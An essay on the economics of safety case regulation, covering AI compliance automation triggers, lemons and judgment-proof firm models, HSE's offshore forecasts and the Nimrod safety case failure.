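AI may eventually make compliance much cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on whether to regulate AI, argue that future systems will be able to test other models, write reports, monitor for incidents and answer regulators' questions. They suggest that some laws should have an "automatability trigger", meaning they would take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at a low price.

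Their example is a law on exporting the weights of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated test could identify the models the law covers. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent, cost at most $10,000 per model, and be available to every regulated firm on fair terms. That maximum is 0.1 per cent of the training cost of a $10 million model.

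A computing threshold tries to confine the burden to companies that can afford it, while this trigger limits the cost for everyone. The trigger would therefore suit a dangerous model made by a small firm, which a size exemption handles badly. The main drawback is that dangerous abilities might arrive before the automated test does. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this and leave policymakers to decide whether they are more worried about regulating too early or too late.

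AI can't remove every compliance cost or delay. Some tests need people, and guarding a data centre is physical work. If a law requires a six-month wait before release, better software won't shorten it.

The benefit to entrants also depends on who has the best models. Suppose compliance work done by hand costs any developer $4 million. An incumbent's unreleased model does 90 per cent of the work, while the best model an entrant can buy does 60 per cent. If we ignore the price of the software, the incumbent now pays $400,000 and the entrant $1.6 million. The entrant is at a disadvantage it didn't have before, but its cost has fallen by $2.4 million. Since a firm's decision to enter depends mainly on its own fixed cost, automation would still make entry easier.

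The price of the software could cancel this gain. If only one company sold a suitable model, it could charge the entrant almost $2.4 million and keep nearly all the saving. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest that regulators approve automated compliance tools only when several suppliers offer them. Open-weight models would help too, because an entrant could run one itself without showing its unreleased product to a competitor.

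Access to AI models is already uneven. Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos, and CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A foreign start-up that depended on the best available model for its compliance work could have suddenly lost access to it.

A trigger could also give incumbents some control over when the law takes effect. If a company that would be regulated owned the only system accurate enough, it could delay the law by keeping the system private or charging more than $10,000 per test. A government could prevent this by paying an independent laboratory to build the test, or by setting a date on which the law takes effect even if no cheap test exists.

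## When excluding a firm is justified

A safety case regime is supposed to keep some firms out. If a company can't show that its plant is safe enough, more competition is a poor reason to let it open. Few people would call the British regime a failure for driving out a drilling rig whose owner wouldn't commit to upgrading it. Even if safety cases reduce entry, critics still have to show that some of the excluded firms should have been allowed in.

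### When nobody can tell who is careful

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) examines one reason for excluding firms. It builds on George Akerlof's explanation of why bad used cars, or "lemons", can drive good ones off the market when buyers can't tell them apart.

Suppose half the companies offering helicopter flights are careful and half are careless. A careful flight costs £220 to provide and is worth £300 to a passenger who knows it is safe. A careless one costs £90 and is worth £100. Passengers can't tell which is which, so they will pay only the average value, £200. The careful companies can't cover their costs, so they leave. Passengers then expect a careless flight, the price falls to £100, and each flight is worth only £10 more than it costs. A rule that excludes careless companies brings the careful ones back and raises that gain to £80.

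Leland found that a minimum standard makes society better off in only some markets. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, he thought certification would probably be better still, since customers who wanted the cheap version could keep buying it. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a standard may or may not be desirable. He also showed that, under different assumptions about suppliers' costs, quality need not be too low without a standard.

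Certification is less useful for an oil platform or a reactor, because most of the people at risk aren't customers. Refiners don't care how safe the platform was, and a reactor's neighbours can't choose a different reactor. Offshore workers can refuse a dangerous job, but few could check a platform's fire calculations. HSE reported that 72 per cent of respondents to the workforce survey for its 1995 evaluation felt more confident about the control of risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case. Acceptance therefore helps a careful operator that would otherwise look no different from a careless one.

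Leland also warned that an industry setting its own standard will probably set it too high. A higher standard leaves fewer sellers, which raises the price. The remaining sellers gain, and they have no reason to consider their customers' losses. British regulators decide which safety cases to accept, but if they treat nuclear operators' unnecessary precautions as good practice, the industry is partly setting its own standard.

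### A firm with £10 million and a £500 million accident

Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it causes, but only up to the value of its assets. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with few assets may therefore start a business whose risks outweigh its benefits, and may then spend too little on safety.

Suppose a firm with £10 million of assets owns a plant that earns £3 million a year before safety costs. Each year the plant has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does £500 million of damage. A protection system costing £1 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The table compares this firm with one that has £1 billion of assets and an identical plant.

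| Average per year (£ million) | £10m firm, no system | £10m firm, with system | £1bn firm, no system | £1bn firm, with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before safety costs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Protection system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Damages the firm expects to pay | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 1 |
| Firm's profit | 2.9 | 1.98 | −2 | 1 |
| Harm the firm doesn't pay for | 4.9 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit to society | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

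The system prevents £4 million of expected harm for £1 million, so both firms should install it. The rich firm will, because it would lose money otherwise. The poor firm would save only £80,000 in expected damages by installing it, so it makes more profit without it. Shavell explains that firms have a stronger incentive to take care if the law holds only careless firms liable, because a firm that takes care then escapes liability completely. Under that rule, the poor firm would still save only £100,000.

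A regulator can solve this by refusing to let the plant open until the firm shows that it has a working system. The firm would still make a profit, so the rule would exclude it only if it couldn't or wouldn't install the system.

Shavell also points out that a firm that follows safety rules doesn't have to pay for the risk that remains. If the plant earned only £1.5 million, then even with the system it would cost society £500,000 a year on average, but the firm would make £480,000 and stay open. A safety case regime can therefore exclude too few firms as well as too many.

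Established firms can also be too poor to pay for an accident. Hopkins puts the cost of the Macondo oil spill at about $40 billion, which would bankrupt most oil companies. But Shavell's argument weakens the case for exempting small firms. California gives low-revenue AI developers lighter duties, and some of them have little to lose if they cause a catastrophe, though a start-up that has raised billions from investors has more at stake.

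### Requiring assets or insurance instead

A government could exclude any firm that couldn't pay for an accident. If it required firms to hold £500 million in assets, the £10 million firm would have to close even if it installed the system. Shavell called this kind of rule "undiscriminating" because it excludes firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst accident. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that the best minimum asset requirement is always below the full possible harm. In one of his examples, the possible harm is 100 and the best minimum is 50.

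Compulsory insurance may better distinguish firms that should stay open from those that should close. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, £500 million of cover would cost the firm £1 million a year with the protection system and £5 million without it. The firm could afford only the lower premium, so it would install the system and stay open. The plant that earned £1.5 million would close, as it should.

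This depends on the insurer knowing how careful the firm is. Shavell shows that if the insurer can't tell, insurance can make the firm less careful, because it has less of its own money at risk. An insurer would therefore want evidence that the system works, which is much of what a safety case contains. Compulsory insurance might change who reads the evidence without making it much cheaper to produce.

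### The forecast for British offshore safety cases

How much exclusion society should tolerate also depends on how far the rules reduce risk. HSE's economists forecast that the offshore rules would bring benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion from 1992 to 2006, against costs of £1.6 billion to £2.5 billion. The lowest forecast benefit was slightly more than the highest forecast cost.

HSE expected most of the benefit to come from preventing smaller accidents through better safety management. It valued these savings at £1.5 billion to £3.5 billion and thought they would start small and grow. It valued the lower risk of a catastrophe like Piper Alpha at £1.1 billion, less than the lowest estimate of the costs. In the 1995 survey, firms reported less than £20 million of financial benefits since 1988, though they all said there were other benefits they couldn't measure.

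HSE took risk figures from the safety cases of 13 installations. Together they implied 4 deaths a year before remedial work and 1.19 after it, a fall of 70 per cent. These were estimates by the operators and their contractors, not counts of actual deaths, and the second figure assumed that they would finish all the work they had planned. HSE used these 13 cases because they contained suitable data, and it hadn't tested whether they represented the industry.

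Neither set of figures proves that safety cases made the industry safer. The first is a forecast, so it can't show what the rules achieved. The second may describe a real improvement, but operators were also responding to the disaster and to other new rules. The three old platforms that accounted for most of the fall were undergoing major modifications, partly for commercial reasons. To isolate the effect of safety cases, HSE would have needed to know what the operators would have done without them.

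### Counting disasters that didn't happen

American agencies normally have to show that the benefits of a new rule justify its costs. Hopkins asked whether safety cases could pass this test and concluded that nobody could do the calculation properly, because disasters are too rare.

Robin Pitblado, a risk expert at the consultancy DNV, compared major North Sea accidents before and after Norway and Britain changed their safety rules. Two accidents killed more than 100 people each in the 1980s: the capsizing of the Alexander Kielland rig in Norwegian waters in 1980, and Piper Alpha in British waters eight years later. At that rate, about six more would have followed in the 25 years after the rules changed, but there were none. Pitblado warned that the numbers were too small to rely on. If two disasters happened at random times in those 33 years, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that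 both fell in the first eight. Even this figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the eight-year period begins with one disaster and ends with the other.

After Macondo, the European Commission attempted what it called a partial cost-benefit analysis, which counted only the accident costs it could measure directly. It assumed that safety cases would halve the losses from major accidents. Hopkins found that the Commission had based this assumption on a halving of injury and death rates in the British industry. He objected that those rates mostly reflect everyday hazards, and that companies with low injury rates have later had disasters. He thought the data on oil and gas leaks were more relevant, because a leak can lead to a major fire. The number of more serious leaks had fallen by at least half, which suggested that the risk had fallen but didn't show by how much.

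The Commission's calculation also gave very little weight to human life. The Commission cited a British value of about $2.4 million a life, which puts the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha at about $400 million, a hundredth of the cost of Macondo. Hopkins mentions a rule of thumb that treats 100 deaths in one accident as 10,000 times as bad as a single death, because disasters harm whole communities. If one life is valued at $10 million, 100 deaths would count as $100 billion under this rule instead of $1 billion. Whether safety cases pass the test could depend on the rule used, even with no new evidence about whether they work.

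Hopkins therefore bases his argument on values. He thinks polluters should pay to prevent damage that they could never fully compensate, and that governments should protect people from corporate negligence whatever it costs the companies. These are good reasons to prevent disasters, but they favour safety cases only if safety cases prevent disasters better than the alternatives do. Hopkins's evidence that they do is mainly expert opinion.

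A regulator can still work out how effective the rules would have to be to justify their cost. If a regime costs £150 million a year and aims to prevent a £10 billion disaster, it breaks even by lowering the yearly chance of that disaster by 1.5 percentage points, for example from one in 50 to one in 200. If it also weakens competition, costing society another £50 million a year, it has to lower the chance by 2 points, which would mean eliminating the one-in-50 risk entirely.

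### Safe firms that can't afford the paperwork

Critics can agree that dangerous firms should be kept out and still object that a safety case tests whether a firm can prove its plant is safe, rather than whether the plant is safe. If a small firm has a safe plant but can't afford analysts to prove it, the regulator may suspect the firm is hiding something.

In the earlier example, the £10 million firm made £1.98 million a year after installing the protection system. If it costs £500,000 a year to show that the system works, the plant still benefits society by £500,000. But if the regulator also demands documents that cost £1.5 million a year and make no difference to safety, the firm will lose £20,000 a year and close, and society will lose the £500,000 benefit.

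Closing the plant could even increase risk if its customers switched to an older plant that would otherwise have shut. If the chance of the same accident at the older plant were 0.5 per cent a year, the expected harm would rise from £1 million a year to £2.5 million.

Customers may also lose from having less choice. Carl Shapiro found that even the best quality standard generally removes some products that people would like to buy. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen go further and argue in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* that a minimum standard makes a market worse off overall by reducing the supply of skill. But they count only gains and losses within the market, so their result doesn't cover harm to outsiders, such as neighbours killed in an explosion.

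### The Nimrod safety case

Spending a lot on a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the danger. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the investigation and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems, which manufactured the aircraft, had prepared its safety case with a Ministry of Defence team between 2001 and 2005. The Review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, put the cost at more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that 40 per cent of the risks remained unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Fuel could leak onto pipes at 400 degrees in a compartment with no fire suppression. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part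 in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment produced long documents, often to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

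Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He wanted them to be shorter and written in-house, with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. In industry, shorter documents would reduce the fixed cost for a newcomer, but in-house writing could be harder for a small firm that relies on consultants.

The Nimrod case doesn't show how often safety cases fail. The ministry owned the aircraft and approved its safety case, whereas an oil company has to satisfy an outside regulator. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* criticised an academic paper on safety cases for giving Nimrod too much attention, and said North Sea data didn't support that paper's negative view.

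### A test for safety spending

A regulator can separate spending that lowers risk from spending that only documents it by asking what anyone would do differently because of the spending. Spending can lower risk if it pays for protection, or for evidence that might change how the firm builds or runs the plant or whether the regulator lets it open. If an analysis would lead to the same decisions whatever it found, the money spent on it only produces a record.

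| Spending | What it could change | Can it lower risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a fire-resistant wall | How far a fire spreads | Yes |
| Testing whether the wall lasts an hour | Whether the firm strengthens it | Yes |
| First study of where gas could leak | Where the firm puts detectors and valves | Yes |
| Repeating that study for an identical platform | Nothing, unless the site or use differs | Usually not |
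| Copying old design records into a new format | Nothing, if staff can already use them | No |

A regulator can decide how much evidence to require by comparing each study's expected benefit with its cost. Suppose a study costs £50,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a danger, and that fixing the danger would bring a net benefit of £1 million. The study is worth £100,000 on average, so the regulator should require it. If the chance were only 1 per cent, the study would be worth £10,000 and the regulator should not require it.

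A study that finds nothing can still pass this test, because nobody knew the result beforehand. Scrutiny also affects firms that the regulator never has to correct. HSE thinks firms' knowledge that its assessors will examine a safety case thoroughly may improve safety as much as the changes the assessors ask for. A regulator should therefore judge each kind of evidence by its effect across many firms, not by whether it changed a particular plant.

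Excluding a firm is justified if it can't afford the necessary protection or the evidence the regulator needs to tell a safe plant from a dangerous one. This will sometimes keep out a firm whose plant is safe but that can't afford to show it. Exclusion isn't justified if the firm can afford both but is kept out by the cost of documents that affect neither the plant's safety nor the regulator's assessment of it.

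Applying the test would take better records than regulators seem to have. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021) observe that supporters have defended safety cases with theory and plausible common-sense arguments, and discuss how researchers could test whether the methods work. HSE could begin with the formal notes its assessors send to firms, since only about a tenth of those in its 1990s sample led to a tangible safety improvement. It could record which parts of a safety case prompt improvements or affect its decision to accept the case, and then stop asking newcomers for the rest.
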